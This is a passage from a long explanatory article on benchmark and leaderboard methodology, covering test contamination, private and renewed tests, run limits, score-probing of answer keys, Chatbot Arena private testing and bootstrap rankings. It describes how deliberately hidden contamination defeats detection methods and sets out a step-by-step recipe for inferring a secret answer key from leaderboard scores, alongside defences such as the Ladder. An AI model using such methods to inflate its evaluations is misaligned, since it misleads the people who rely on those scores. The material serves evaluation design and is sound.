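The method can overestimate or underestimate memorization. A model may reconstruct a question from its distinctive options without having seen it, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. A model may also fail to reconstruct a question it trained on. Still, for every model the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so memory of this kind is unlikely to account for most of the scores.

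Contamination is hardest to detect reliably when a developer wants to hide it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers written by a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points more than clean training did. They then tested ten detection methods, rating each by how often it would pick the seen question from a pair of one seen and one unseen question, where guessing would score 50%. The best method reached 89% but needed data similar to the training data. Several methods without that requirement reached about 73%.

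After a short period of reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the detection methods became less accurate, but the model kept much of its advantage. It scored 45.6% on average, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages on clean data. When the researchers instead contaminated a finished reasoning model, nearly all the methods did little better than chance. An operator therefore can't treat a clean test result as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

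### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers can better estimate the effect of contamination by deliberately training models on test problems, because they then know what each model has seen. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to how many problems the models solved, but at around 100 copies they solved nearly all of them. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

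In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), however, the gains remained after rewording. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on a fact that nobody could work out from the task. One copy of a model trained on the facts for half of the tasks and another copy on the facts for the rest, so for each task one copy had seen the fact and the other had not. Across two models and two types of task, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording. The sizes of these gains depend on Singh's settings, which included applying the extra training at less than half strength.

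The two results probably differ because of what the models had to remember. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a worked solution, sometimes over a thousand words long, while Singh's had to recall one fact and choose an option. Multiple-choice benchmarks are closer to Singh's test, so a model that keeps its score when an operator rewords the questions may still have seen the originals. Schaeffer's models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies. A few copies might therefore be enough for a commercial model.

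Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) studied systems that search the web repeatedly before answering. Their main test system found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 90.2% of the questions for which its searches found no sites linked to the benchmark. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from a US medical licensing exam set. The estimated inflation of scores was never more than 4%, partly because the systems would have answered many of these questions correctly anyway.

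MedHopQA's best systems also searched the web, but because the answers were private, they should have found source pages rather than an answer key. This would no longer hold if a team posted its answers online. An operator can reduce the risk by giving every system the same fixed collection of documents to search, or by logging the pages each system visits.

### Private and regularly renewed tests

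The categories in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) include fully public tests, tests with public questions and private answers, and private tests that are either available to researchers or closed to everyone. Making a test more private makes it harder to train on, but also makes the results harder to check.

Outsiders who see only a score cannot tell whether a model failed because of its knowledge, the question's wording or a faulty answer key. Cruz and Aji (2026) add in *LLM Olympiad* that secrecy makes it harder to learn from a change in scores. Secrecy can also push researchers towards the public part of a benchmark. MedMCQA's test answers are private and can be used only through a leaderboard, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used its validation questions, whose answers are public. A company with privileged access to a private test would gain an advantage that outsiders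 could not see.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, publishes its method, its results and 10 to 20 sample grammar questions per language, drawn from material never used in the live test. Readers can judge the style and difficulty without seeing a scored question. They still have to trust the answer key, so an operator would do well to let a few outside experts inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

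Keeping a test private doesn't guarantee that it stays out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that material from restricted benchmarks may still get there indirectly, for example through collections assembled from many sources or through training on another model's output. Detection methods find only past exposure, so a clean result today doesn't show that the next model will be clean.

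Regularly renewing the questions deals with this better, but somebody has to keep writing and checking them, and scores from one version may not be comparable with those from the next. New questions can also expose contamination in the old ones. Cruz and Aji cite a 2024 study in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set, and accuracy fell by up to 13% for some models. An operator can run the same check by occasionally adding a small new set and looking for models that drop much more than the others, though a drop across all models may only mean that the new questions are harder.

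Cruz and Aji propose an occasional sealed exam. Developers would know the rules in advance, but not the questions or even the types of task. They would have to commit to one version of their model before the organisers ran every entry under the same conditions. Before the exam, the organisers would publish a short code calculated from the encrypted test file, which would reveal any later change to the file. Afterwards they would release the questions and the scoring program so that others could check the results.

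This is close to a BioCreative track, except that the task is secret and the entries run centrally. Secrecy suits a test of general ability better than a test for a particular job. Database curators who want software to list genes have no reason to hide the task, because they want teams to build specially for it. A leaderboard that adds models all year would also need a new exam each time its organizers wanted sealed results, because publishing an exam ends its secrecy.

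Whichever method an operator chooses, readers need to know what precautions it took. Angulo and colleagues had outsiders examine 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers, and none of the documents dealt with all five types of contamination. The outsiders often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so the detailed figures are rough. Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing a short record with every score and allowing "unknown" as an entry, since that will be the accurate answer about training data for most commercial models.

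### Copyright, patient records and licences

Organisers can publish a test only if they have the right to distribute its texts. In the first edition, the gene-function task needed full papers, and the organisers chose the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* because they had an arrangement to use its text freely. Teams received 212 of its articles from 1998 to 2002, according to *Evaluation of BioCreAtIvE assessment of task 2*. Using a single journal is legally simple, but the results can't show how well systems would handle the style and subjects of other journals.

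Islamaj and colleagues had more choice two decades later. They looked for articles with no restrictions on sharing and tried to cover as many journals as possible. Organisers still need to read the licences, even for papers that are free to read, because some open licences forbid commercial use, which matters if a company runs the leaderboard, and some forbid sharing altered versions, which could include annotated text.

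An organiser without permission to share the texts can release only the annotations and the papers' identifiers, and let teams fetch the texts themselves. Some texts may have changed or been removed by then. Before the second edition, BioCreative's organisers went back to the abstracts that the gene mention sentences had come from. A few were no longer in Medline, the source database, and the organisers had to substitute others.

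Patient records are harder to share because patients have a right to privacy regardless of the licence. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that health information protected by US law generally cannot leave an institution's control, so a hospital can often use only a model that runs on its own computers. For the same reason, an organiser who holds such records usually can't test a hosted model on them, and may not be able to publish them after the deadline.

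Clinical notes can be shared once names and other identifying details are removed, usually under an agreement. BioCreative's call for its ninth edition included the track on splitting clinical notes into sentences, which used notes from MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Researchers who want those records must complete training in handling patient data and sign an agreement not to pass them on. Controlled access also protects the test to some extent, because model developers cannot collect the notes from the open web. But that protection depends on every user keeping the agreement, and the requirements discourage teams that only want to try the task.

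When even an agreement is not enough, the organisers can keep the records in one place and run the systems there, as the ClinIQLink organisers did with their questions. Teams then can't read the texts on which their systems failed, so the organisers need to provide another way to study the errors, such as invented notes that show the same problems.

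## Limiting submissions and feedback

A team can infer something about a secret answer key from every score it gets back. Shared tasks limit this by capping the number of runs and withholding scores until after the deadline. A live leaderboard usually returns a score after every submission, which the entrant can use to decide what to try next.

### Run limits in BioCreative

*Evaluation of text data mining for database curation* reports that the 2002 KDD Cup let each team submit up to three times and that its 18 teams submitted 32 runs. BioCreative's limits have been similar. The gene mention task allowed four runs per team in the first edition and three in the second. The gene normalization task in the third edition also allowed three. The protein-interaction tasks in the third edition allowed five, plus another five from teams that connected a live server.

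Organisers allow more than one run because a team may want to compare several methods or show different trade-offs. In the 2010 abstract-selection task, a team from the University of Aveiro submitted five runs with the same area under the curve, so the runs were probably one ranked list cut off at different points. One run found 97% of the relevant abstracts but classified only 48% of all abstracts correctly, while another found 21% of the relevant ones and classified 87% of all abstracts correctly. Krallinger and colleagues printed the scores of every run, so a curator can see both results.

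Teams received no test-set scores until after the deadline. For the 2010 protein tasks, the organisers gave them the scoring program and labelled training and development data, so they could measure their progress on that data as often as they liked.

Organisers also ask how each system works. For the 2006 gene mention task, they requested a short summary from every team and printed the summaries in rank order. The call for the ninth BioCreative set the deadline for system papers one week after the results.

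### Open and closed runs

In the first edition, teams marked each gene mention run as closed or open. Closed runs used no outside word lists, such as lists of known gene names, while open runs could use anything. These categories let readers tell whether a team did well because of its method or a better list.

The second edition dropped the restriction. According to *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition*, IBM's winning system scored 0.8721, 0.0323 more than the same system without its optional parts. The most useful part was a method for learning from unannotated abstracts, which added 0.0209 on its own. IBM beat the runner-up by only 0.0038, so the choice of extra resources could easily have decided their order. In 2010, four of the ten abstract-selection teams trained on data from outside the task, such as material from earlier BioCreative editions.

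The MedHopQA organisers encouraged teams to use any training data. A closed category of the old kind would make little sense there, because every large language model has already learned from a huge amount of outside text. An operator can still separate systems that search the web from those that do not, and can ask entrants to name the underlying model.

### How scores reveal answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its leaderboard returns the exact accuracy of each submission. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject can still climb the table:

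1. Submit 100 files of random answers. Most will score within about three points of 50%.
2. Reverse every answer in each file that scored below 50%. The files are now about 51.3% right on average.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the 100 files.

The majority answers will be about 60% right, because each file's slight lean towards the correct answers adds up over many files. They would be about 52% right with three files and about 79% right with 1,000. On new questions, the entrant would again score 50%.

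Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015). The attack is an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, in which repeated feedback on one test leads to gains that do not carry over to new data. Developers can overfit more mildly without intending to, by keeping each change that raises the score and dropping each one that lowers it.

Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, the Ladder mechanism. The leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of three points, nearly all the random files in the example would leave the displayed score unchanged. Blum and Hardt proved that under the Ladder, the error in the displayed scores grows only very slowly with the number of submissions. The mechanism also hides small real improvements, although on a test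 of 1,000 questions an operator can't easily tell a one-point improvement from luck.

Few leaderboards work this way. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) lists 47 submissions that one entrant made to the validation leaderboard of a contest on computer models of cells, with the score for each. The first scored 0.1041, which would have placed 608th among 1,458 teams. Another early submission scored 0.1081, which would have placed 12 places higher, so entrants had good reason to seek gains of a few thousandths of a point.

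BioCreative has leaderboards of this kind too. After the eighth edition's track on biomedical relations ended, BioCreative (2023) opened one that has no closing date and gives feedback on the test set. Its top three scores are 0.7785, 0.7725 and 0.7713, and the table doesn't show how many attempts each user made.

The *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (2024) describes a contest on detecting AI-written sentences that separated development from final testing more clearly. Each participant could submit up to 100 runs on a development set. Each team then had three runs on a new test set, and only those counted for the ranking. Afterwards the organisers opened an unofficial phase with up to 999 submissions on the same test set, whose labels remain private. This phase is useful for later researchers, but 999 scores are enough to fit a test set of moderate size, so its results deserve less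 trust than the official ones.

### Five runs on MedHopQA

The runner-up in MedHopQA, the UETQuintet team from Hanoi, made five official submissions. Nguyen and colleagues report what the team changed each time. The test had 1,000 questions, so a gain of 0.001 in exact match is one more correct answer.

| Run | Change from the previous run | Exact match | Extra correct answers | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
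| 1 | Used only short extracts from a search engine | 0.755 | – | 0.812 |
| 2 | Added Wikipedia passages for yes-or-no questions | 0.783 | 28 | 0.832 |
| 3 | Rewrote short answers to match Wikipedia page titles | 0.811 | 28 | 0.836 |
| 4 | Added Wikipedia passages for the other questions | 0.829 | 18 | 0.851 |
| 5 | Reran questions that had failed with errors, and tried a stronger model on some | 0.840 | 11 | 0.863 |

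Runs 2 and 4 gave the model more information, which should also help on new questions of the same kind. Run 3 mostly improved the wording, raising exact match by 2.8 points but the concept score by only 0.4. That gain would probably carry over to other questions written from Wikipedia, but not to a test whose answer key follows a different naming convention.

Run 5 is harder to interpret because it both fixed crashes and used a stronger model for some questions. Answering questions on which the system had crashed improves the software but is weak evidence about the method. The paper does not explain how the team chose the questions for the stronger model, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

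The improvement is too large to be mainly overfitting, because the team gained 85 answers out of 1,000 and a team can learn very little about those answers from five scores. To measure how much of the gain was real, the organisers could run the first and fifth versions, unchanged, on 1,000 new questions from the same writers. If the fifth version still led by about 8.5 points, the gain would be real. If it led by only five, about 3.5 points would probably have come from fitting the first test, allowing for sampling error. Both versions would score lower if the new questions were harder, so the gap matters more than the scores.

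Another team's score dropped considerably between familiar and unseen questions. In *Evaluating Advanced Prompting on Gemini Flash for Multi-Hop Biomedical QA*, Bajaber and Alliheedi (2025) describe refining a prompt on the 45 practice questions until it reached 0.84 in exact match. The same prompt scored 0.681 on the blind test. They attribute the drop to gaps in the model's knowledge and to badly formatted answers, but both problems should have affected the practice questions too. The drop was probably due in part to choosing the prompt for its score on those 45 questions.

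They used their four official runs well, though, submitting a planned comparison rather than four attempts at a high score. The full prompt scored 0.681, a plain prompt with the same formatting rules scored 0.434, and a newer model with the full prompt scored 0.677. The fourth run removed a line telling the model that it would be kidnapped if it answered wrongly, and scored 0.640. This smaller difference is less certain than the one between the full and plain prompts, because they ran each version only once, with a setting that makes answers vary.

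### What the MedHopQA teams saw, and when

How far UETQuintet could have adapted to the test depends on whether it saw each score before preparing the next run. The call for the edition gives 12 May 2025 as the date for both test predictions and evaluation results, which suggests that the organisers planned to score everything at the end. The schedule evidently slipped, because Jung and colleagues, who won the track, report accessing the models for their official runs on 1 June.

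Neither the call nor the abstract of *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* makes clear whether Codabench, the contest platform, showed a score after each upload. Organisers can set up such platforms either way. UETQuintet's run numbers go from 302553 to 302816. If these are the platform's own numbers, the team uploaded its runs separately, with other people's uploads in between, and could have checked its score each time if the platform showed one. Organisers could settle this by stating in the overview when scores became visible.

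Taktashov and colleagues scored 0.43 in the official round. After the event, they rebuilt their system and scored 0.55 on the same test through Codabench. They tested individual components on the 45 practice questions, so most of their decisions did not depend on the test set.

Jung and colleagues went much further, reporting about 20 configurations on the test set in their 2026 paper. These include single components and the official configurations, and their scores range from 0.78 to 0.87. The team calculated the scores themselves, which requires the answers, although *MedHopQA* describes the answers as withheld. Perhaps the organisers gave them to participants after the event. A run limit does not restrict how often a team can test its system if the team can score its own runs.

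### Why the best of several runs looks too good

Even without any feedback, a team that submits several runs and reports the best one will tend to overstate its system's accuracy, because each score depends partly on whether the questions happen to suit the system. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a system that would answer 80% of all such questions correctly, it is about 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 6.0 points on a test of 45.

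If a team submits three equally good runs, the highest score will on average be 0.85 standard errors above their true level by chance alone. With 27 runs, the figure is about 2.0.

The excess is smaller when the runs resemble one another, because chance then affects their scores in similar ways. If the correlation between their scores is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The table gives the average excess in percentage points for equally good systems with a true score of 80%.

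| Runs | Excess in standard errors | 1,000 questions, independent runs | 1,000 questions, correlation 0.75 | 45 questions, independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 11.9 |

Allowing three to five runs on a large test therefore does little harm, but a team that tries many prompts on 45 questions can greatly overestimate its system's performance. The systems in these examples are equally good, so all of the excess in the best score is luck. When the runs differ in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one also tends to pick a better system, so part of the higher score reflects better performance.

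Organisers often rank each team by its best run. The 2006 gene mention table does this. MultiClinSum-2, a shared task on summarising clinical cases, allows five runs per language and puts only the best on the leaderboard (*Evaluation Metrics*). An organiser could avoid this by asking each team to name its main run before the deadline. The other runs could still appear in the results, marked as comparisons.

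### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The largest dispute about choosing the best of many attempts concerns Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

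If the 27 versions had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high. Singh, Nan and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, whose ratings differed by 17 points. Differences of that size can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

The paper also criticizes the site for giving companies with many models far more of the visitors' questions and votes, which they could use for training. In the paper's experiments, training on such data improved results on a set of similar questions by up to 112%.

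The operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They replied that their policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test unreleased models, and that it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more versions than another. They also pointed out that the ratings reflect new votes from real users.

If the operators discard the votes from private testing and rate the released model again, a version that scored well by luck will fall back to its true level. But fresh votes do not help if a company has used 27 attempts to find out what voters like. A version that wins votes with a friendlier tone will keep winning them after release, even if its answers are no more accurate.

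Singh, Nan and colleagues asked the operators to limit the number of private versions, publish the limit and stop companies from withdrawing scores. The operators had already promised stricter rules in April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, after Meta entered a conversational version of Llama 4. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. The stricter rules address mismatches between tested and released models, but do not by themselves limit the number of attempts.

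### How much overfitting contests have produced

Adaptive overfitting is easy to demonstrate in theory, but studies of real contests have found less of it than one might expect. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle typically shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. The study compared the two sets of scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

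The *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) gives similar evidence from a Chinese contest on finding patients' symptoms and other traits in biomedical papers. Teams could submit five runs a day on a development set and later three a day on the test set, with a leaderboard in both phases. The best score fell from 0.8071 on the development set to 0.7389 on the test set, probably because the test set was harder rather than because of overfitting. The organisers' baseline fell by almost the same amount, and the best team's lead over it went from 8.20 to 8.37 points. The test-set lead may be slightly inflated, though, since teams could make repeated attempts in that phase too.

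These results only partly apply to language-model leaderboards. Kaggle picks winners by their scores on the hidden part of the test data, so contestants have a reason to avoid overfitting the visible part. On most public leaderboards the visible score is the final one, and companies advertise it. An operator who wants Kaggle's protection against overfitting needs hidden test data as well as a live table.

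### Evaluation by live server

Organisers can also ask teams to put their systems online, then send texts directly to those systems. This makes manual answers impractical and lets organisers measure speed and reliability, which they cannot do from a file of answers.

BioCreative's first attempt was a prototype called the BioCreative MetaServer, which Leitner, Krallinger and colleagues (2008) describe in *Introducing meta-services for biomedical information extraction*. Twelve teams connected their programs to it. When a user requested information about one of some 22,800 abstracts, the MetaServer sent the request to the programs and combined their answers, with a target of about 10 seconds. It stored the answers and returned them the next time a user requested the same abstract.

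In 2010 the organisers of the protein-interaction tasks used it for scoring. Only two of the ten teams in the abstract-selection task and one of the eight in the experimental-methods task took part online. That last team processed a full paper in 3.7 seconds on average, and its best online run had almost the same F-measure as its best offline run, about 52%.

A larger trial followed in 2017 as part of the intermediate round V.5. *Next generation community assessment of biomedical entity recognition web servers* (Pérez-Pérez, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes BeCalm, a platform that sent more than four million requests to 15 servers over eight weeks. Of 26 registered teams, 13 took part according to the results section, or 15 according to the abstract. A dropout rate of about half is not unusual for BioCreative, but far fewer teams remained than take part in its popular tracks.

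BeCalm measured how quickly each server answered, how long it ran between failures and how long it took to recover. The fastest server averaged 1.07 seconds per request and the slowest about two and a half hours. Nine servers ran without interruption, including one that returned an empty file every time. Its reliability figures were still perfect because the track did not score the quality of the answers. An operator who reports speed or reliability should therefore report accuracy alongside it.

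The teams could follow their own figures on a live dashboard throughout. This feedback is less risky than feedback on answers, since a server that becomes faster during the test will usually be faster for real users too. The obvious way to cheat was to store and reuse answers. The organisers prohibited this and checked for it by randomly altering some documents between requests. A server that returned the same annotations for every version was probably using stored answers. A leaderboard operator could adapt the check by changing the details in a few questions and looking for models that still give the old answers.

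Servers suit companies that don't want to hand over their software, but they share some disadvantages with commercial language models. Outsiders can't inspect the code, sensitive texts have to leave the organiser's machines, and the system behind an address may change or disappear. Jung and colleagues guarded against the last problem by publishing the exact identifier of every model they used and the date they accessed it. A leaderboard operator can publish the same details with each score, and retest a model when its maker changes the version.

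## Ranking the systems

Even when no team has fitted its system to the test, the final ranking depends partly on luck. A different sample of texts would have suited some systems better and others worse, and teams with close scores might have changed places. Organisers don't need to annotate more texts to estimate how likely that is.

### Redrawing the test sentences

IBM won the 2006 gene mention task by only 0.0038. To find out how much of that was luck, the organisers would ideally have annotated many more sets of 5,000 sentences and scored everyone on each. They used the bootstrap instead, a method that treats the test set as a stand-in for all the sentences it came from and draws new tests out of it. *Overview of BioCreative II gene mention recognition* describes how they applied it to the best run of each of the 19 teams that took part in the workshop (two others had submitted runs but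 did not take part):

1. Draw 5,000 sentences at random from the 5,000 test sentences, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some sentences come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Calculate every team's F-measure on the sentences drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each pair of teams, count how often the first beat the second. If it won more than 95% of the redraws, call the difference statistically significant.

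| Rank | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Significantly better than ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8848 | 0.8597 | 0.8721 | 4–19 |
| 2 | 0.8930 | 0.8449 | 0.8683 | 6–19 |
| 3 | 0.8493 | 0.8828 | 0.8657 | 6–19 |
| 4 | 0.8727 | 0.8541 | 0.8633 | 7–19 |
| 5 | 0.8577 | 0.8680 | 0.8628 | 7–19 |
| 6 | 0.8271 | 0.8932 | 0.8589 | 7–19 |
| 7 | 0.8697 | 0.8255 | 0.8470 | 8–19 |

The test therefore found no significant difference among the top three. Gaps of about 0.0123 or more were significant, and gaps of about 0.0035 or less were not. Between those limits, the result depended on the pair. The third team was significantly ahead of the sixth with a gap of 0.0068, while the 12th was not significantly ahead of the 13th with a gap of 0.0094. This is probably because strong systems agree on most sentences. Their scores rise and fall together from one redraw to the next, so even a small gap between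 them persists.

The 95% level overstates the certainty of individual entries in the last column. Nineteen teams make 171 pairs, and for each pair of equally good teams, the procedure has about a 10% chance of marking one as better (5% in each direction). The bootstrap also accounts only for the luck of which sentences the test contained, not for mistakes in the answer key or the advantage of teams that submitted several runs and were ranked by their best.

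### Why the size of the test matters

Suppose system A is right and system B wrong on 30% of questions, B is right and A wrong on 20%, and they do equally well on the rest. A is then ten points ahead. On a test of 10 questions, A would win only 59% of the redraws. It would win about 91% on 100 questions, short of the 95% threshold, and practically all on 1,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

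The gene normalization test of the same edition had only 262 abstracts, mentioning 785 genes. Morgan and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 250 abstracts and recorded each team's rank on every set. In general, score gaps of 0.04 or more were significant, while gaps of less than 0.03 were not, even at the 90% level. The top seven of the 20 teams scored between 0.771 and 0.810, a range of 0.039, so the test could barely separate the first from the seventh.

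The differences were also tested using macro-averaged scores, which give every abstract equal weight. The winner's lead over the runner-up grew from 0.006 to 0.029, and its lead over the third team became significant. The top seven kept their order, but the team in 16th place moved up to 13th. Organisers should therefore choose one average before seeing the results.

### Printing ties

A numbered table hides all of this unless the organisers print the ties. The organisers of the 2013 chemical-names track added two columns for the purpose. As *CHEMDNER* explains, they redrew the 2,478 test abstracts that contained annotations 1,000 times and calculated how much each team's F-measure varied, as a standard deviation. They then listed which other teams had scored within two standard deviations of that team's score. These are the top eight of the 26 teams that marked every chemical name in the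 text:

| Row | Team | F-measure | Standard deviation | Range of tied rows | Group | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 87.39% | 0.37 | A–C | 1 | 1 |
| B | 231 | 87.11% | 0.37 | A–C | 1 | 2 |
| C | 179 | 86.86% | 0.41 | A–E | 2 | 3 |
| D | 184 | 86.58% | 0.39 | C–F | 3 | 4 |
| E | 198 | 86.47% | 0.38 | C–F | 3 | 5 |
| F | 197 | 86.08% | 0.45 | D–F | 4 | 6 |
| G | 192 | 85.05% | 0.44 | G–H | 5 | 7 |
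| H | 233 | 84.75% | 0.40 | G–H | 5 | 8 |

The organisers' summary of the participants gave group numbers in place of ranks, so two teams could both claim first place. But the groups can mislead. Team 179 is alone in group 2 although its score was not significantly different from either score in group 1. Team 173 ties with 179, and 179 ties with 198, but 173 is ahead of 198. No scheme that puts each team in a single group can show this, so the range column is more useful than the group number.

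The rule for the ranges is also rough because it accounts for variation in only one team's score. It would miss some real differences between teams that make nearly the same mistakes and, if the two scores varied independently, would treat some chance differences as real. Comparing each pair of teams on the same redraws, as the gene mention organisers did, avoids both problems and needs no extra data.

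### A different mix of texts, a different winner

The bootstrap assumes that new texts would resemble those in the test. The gene mention test did not resemble the literature as a whole, because half of its sentences came from documents chosen as likely to contain gene names. The second-place team, whose system had higher precision than the first-place system, notes in its summary that it came first when an analysis reweighted the sentences to match a random sample of Medline.

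In a hypothetical example, system A finds more genes than system B but also returns more wrong names, especially in sentences with few genes.

| Sentences | Genes in the text | A: right | A: wrong | B: right | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in genes | 900 | 800 | 80 | 760 | 60 |
| Poor in genes | 100 | 85 | 40 | 82 | 15 |

If the test has equal numbers of gene-rich and gene-poor sentences, A wins with an F-measure of 0.883 to B's 0.878. If gene-poor sentences are nine times as common, the wrong names in them count nine times as much, and B wins by 0.86 to 0.82.

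The second order would be more useful to someone who wants to process all of Medline, and the first to a curator who reads only papers about genes. The organisers wrote that the score on their test did not guarantee performance on other texts, and that the competition was "not a horse race". Organisers who know how common each kind of text is in real use can publish a score reweighted to match, next to the official one.

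### Unstable winners in medical imaging

Researchers in medical image analysis, a neighbouring field, were slower to examine the rankings in their contests. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) covered 150 contests held up to the end of 2016, comprising 549 tasks. A statistical test was reported for only 6% of the tasks, and the median task had 20 test cases.

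They then reanalysed 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline a structure in an image. When they redrew the test cases 1,000 times, the winner's first place was stable in 21% of the tasks when the score measured the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's, in 11% when it measured the largest distance between the two outlines, and in 9% when it measured that distance but ignored the most extreme values. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could take first place if the right single test case was left out.

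The scoring rules affected the rankings as much as the choice of cases did. One program moved from tenth and last place to first when the score changed from the largest distance to a variant of it. Rankings were more stable when organisers averaged each team's scores before ranking than when they ranked the teams on each case and averaged the ranks. Means also gave more stable rankings than medians.

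Many contests also had no stated rule for cases where a team returned no result, and some averaged only the cases it did return. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing programs would have won if their teams had withheld the worst results. A language-model leaderboard has the same weakness if it leaves out questions that a model refused to answer or on which its server failed. Counting these questions as wrong removes the incentive to withhold answers, as long as the operator retries after faults the model did not cause.

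These figures come from contests held more than ten years ago. Since then, Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, have published software that lets organisers analyse and plot results with their uncertainty. More recent guidance, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, lists unstable rankings among the standard mistakes and warns that the winner may be due to chance. BioCreative's main text-mining tests used far more than 20 cases, so its rankings were probably more stable than these, but the gene normalization results show many ties even with a few hundred abstracts.

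### What a rank leaves out

A rank also does not show which answers a system got right, and two systems with similar scores may get quite different answers right. Morgan and colleagues took the best run from each of the 20 gene normalization teams and counted how many teams had returned each gene. They then scored the list of genes that at least a given number of teams had returned.

| Minimum votes | Right genes | Wrong genes | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
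|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.110 | 0.197 |
| 15 | 470 | 13 | 0.973 | 0.599 | 0.741 |
| 10 | 623 | 51 | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.854 |
| 8 | 667 | 103 | 0.866 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 714 | 221 | 0.764 | 0.910 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 763 | 2,522 | 0.232 | 0.972 | 0.375 |

When a gene needs votes from at least ten teams, half of the total, the list contains 623 right genes and 51 wrong ones. Precision is 623/674 = 0.924, recall is 623/785 = 0.794 and the F-measure is 0.854, compared with 0.810 for the best single system. Any minimum from five to 13 votes beats the best system. Voting works because the teams tended to find the same right genes but made different mistakes, so most of the wrong genes had only one vote.

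Morgan and colleagues also trained programs to weigh the votes. They divided the test abstracts into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, reached an average F-measure of 0.92 with all 20 systems. A simpler method, naive Bayes, reached only 0.83, less than the plain vote, probably because it treats the teams' votes as independent, the same doubtful assumption as in the 2010 silver standard. With only the five best teams, the support vector machine scored 0.86 according to the table and 0.88 according to the text. The lower-ranked teams therefore contributed to the result, as they did with the genes that only one team found.

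The gene mention organisers tested how much the lower-ranked teams contributed when the teams' results were combined. Their best combination scored 0.9066, and another, made with a different learning method, scored 0.9050. When they left out the teams ranked 11th and below, the second combination's score fell to 0.8940, a significant drop. Even the last team, with an F-measure of 0.4802, found eight gene names that no other team did.

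These combinations had one advantage over the teams because they were trained on test answers, though never on the ones they were scored on. The advantage was probably small in the gene mention task, where a version that was given only the words of the sentences, without the teams' answers, scored 0.6640. To use such a combination, a database's curators would still have to run all the systems and annotate some texts of their own to train it.

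An operator can make this kind of analysis possible by publishing a table of whether each system got each question right, along with the totals. Outsiders can also use the table to compare systems question by question and see which ones would complement each other. It doesn't reveal private questions, but a company that has kept its model's answers could work out which were wrong, so the operator may want to release the table only when it retires the questions.

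### Fixed-question leaderboards

Many language-model leaderboards still give a score and a rank with no indication of uncertainty, as *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, points out. *MÖVE* reports a 95% confidence interval for each model, the range in which its true score plausibly lies. It also reports how many neighbouring models have intervals that do not overlap, and how many models the test cannot separate from the leader. It calculates the intervals by resampling questions within a fixed set of datasets, so they do not include uncertainty from the choice of datasets.

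The word-meaning leaderboard in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also gives a rank range, the span of places a model takes when the operators redraw the 4,861 test items. They call a difference significant only if a paired comparison of both models' results on the same items supports it. Two models with overlapping intervals can pass that test, because a hard item lowers both scores and so is no evidence of which model is better.

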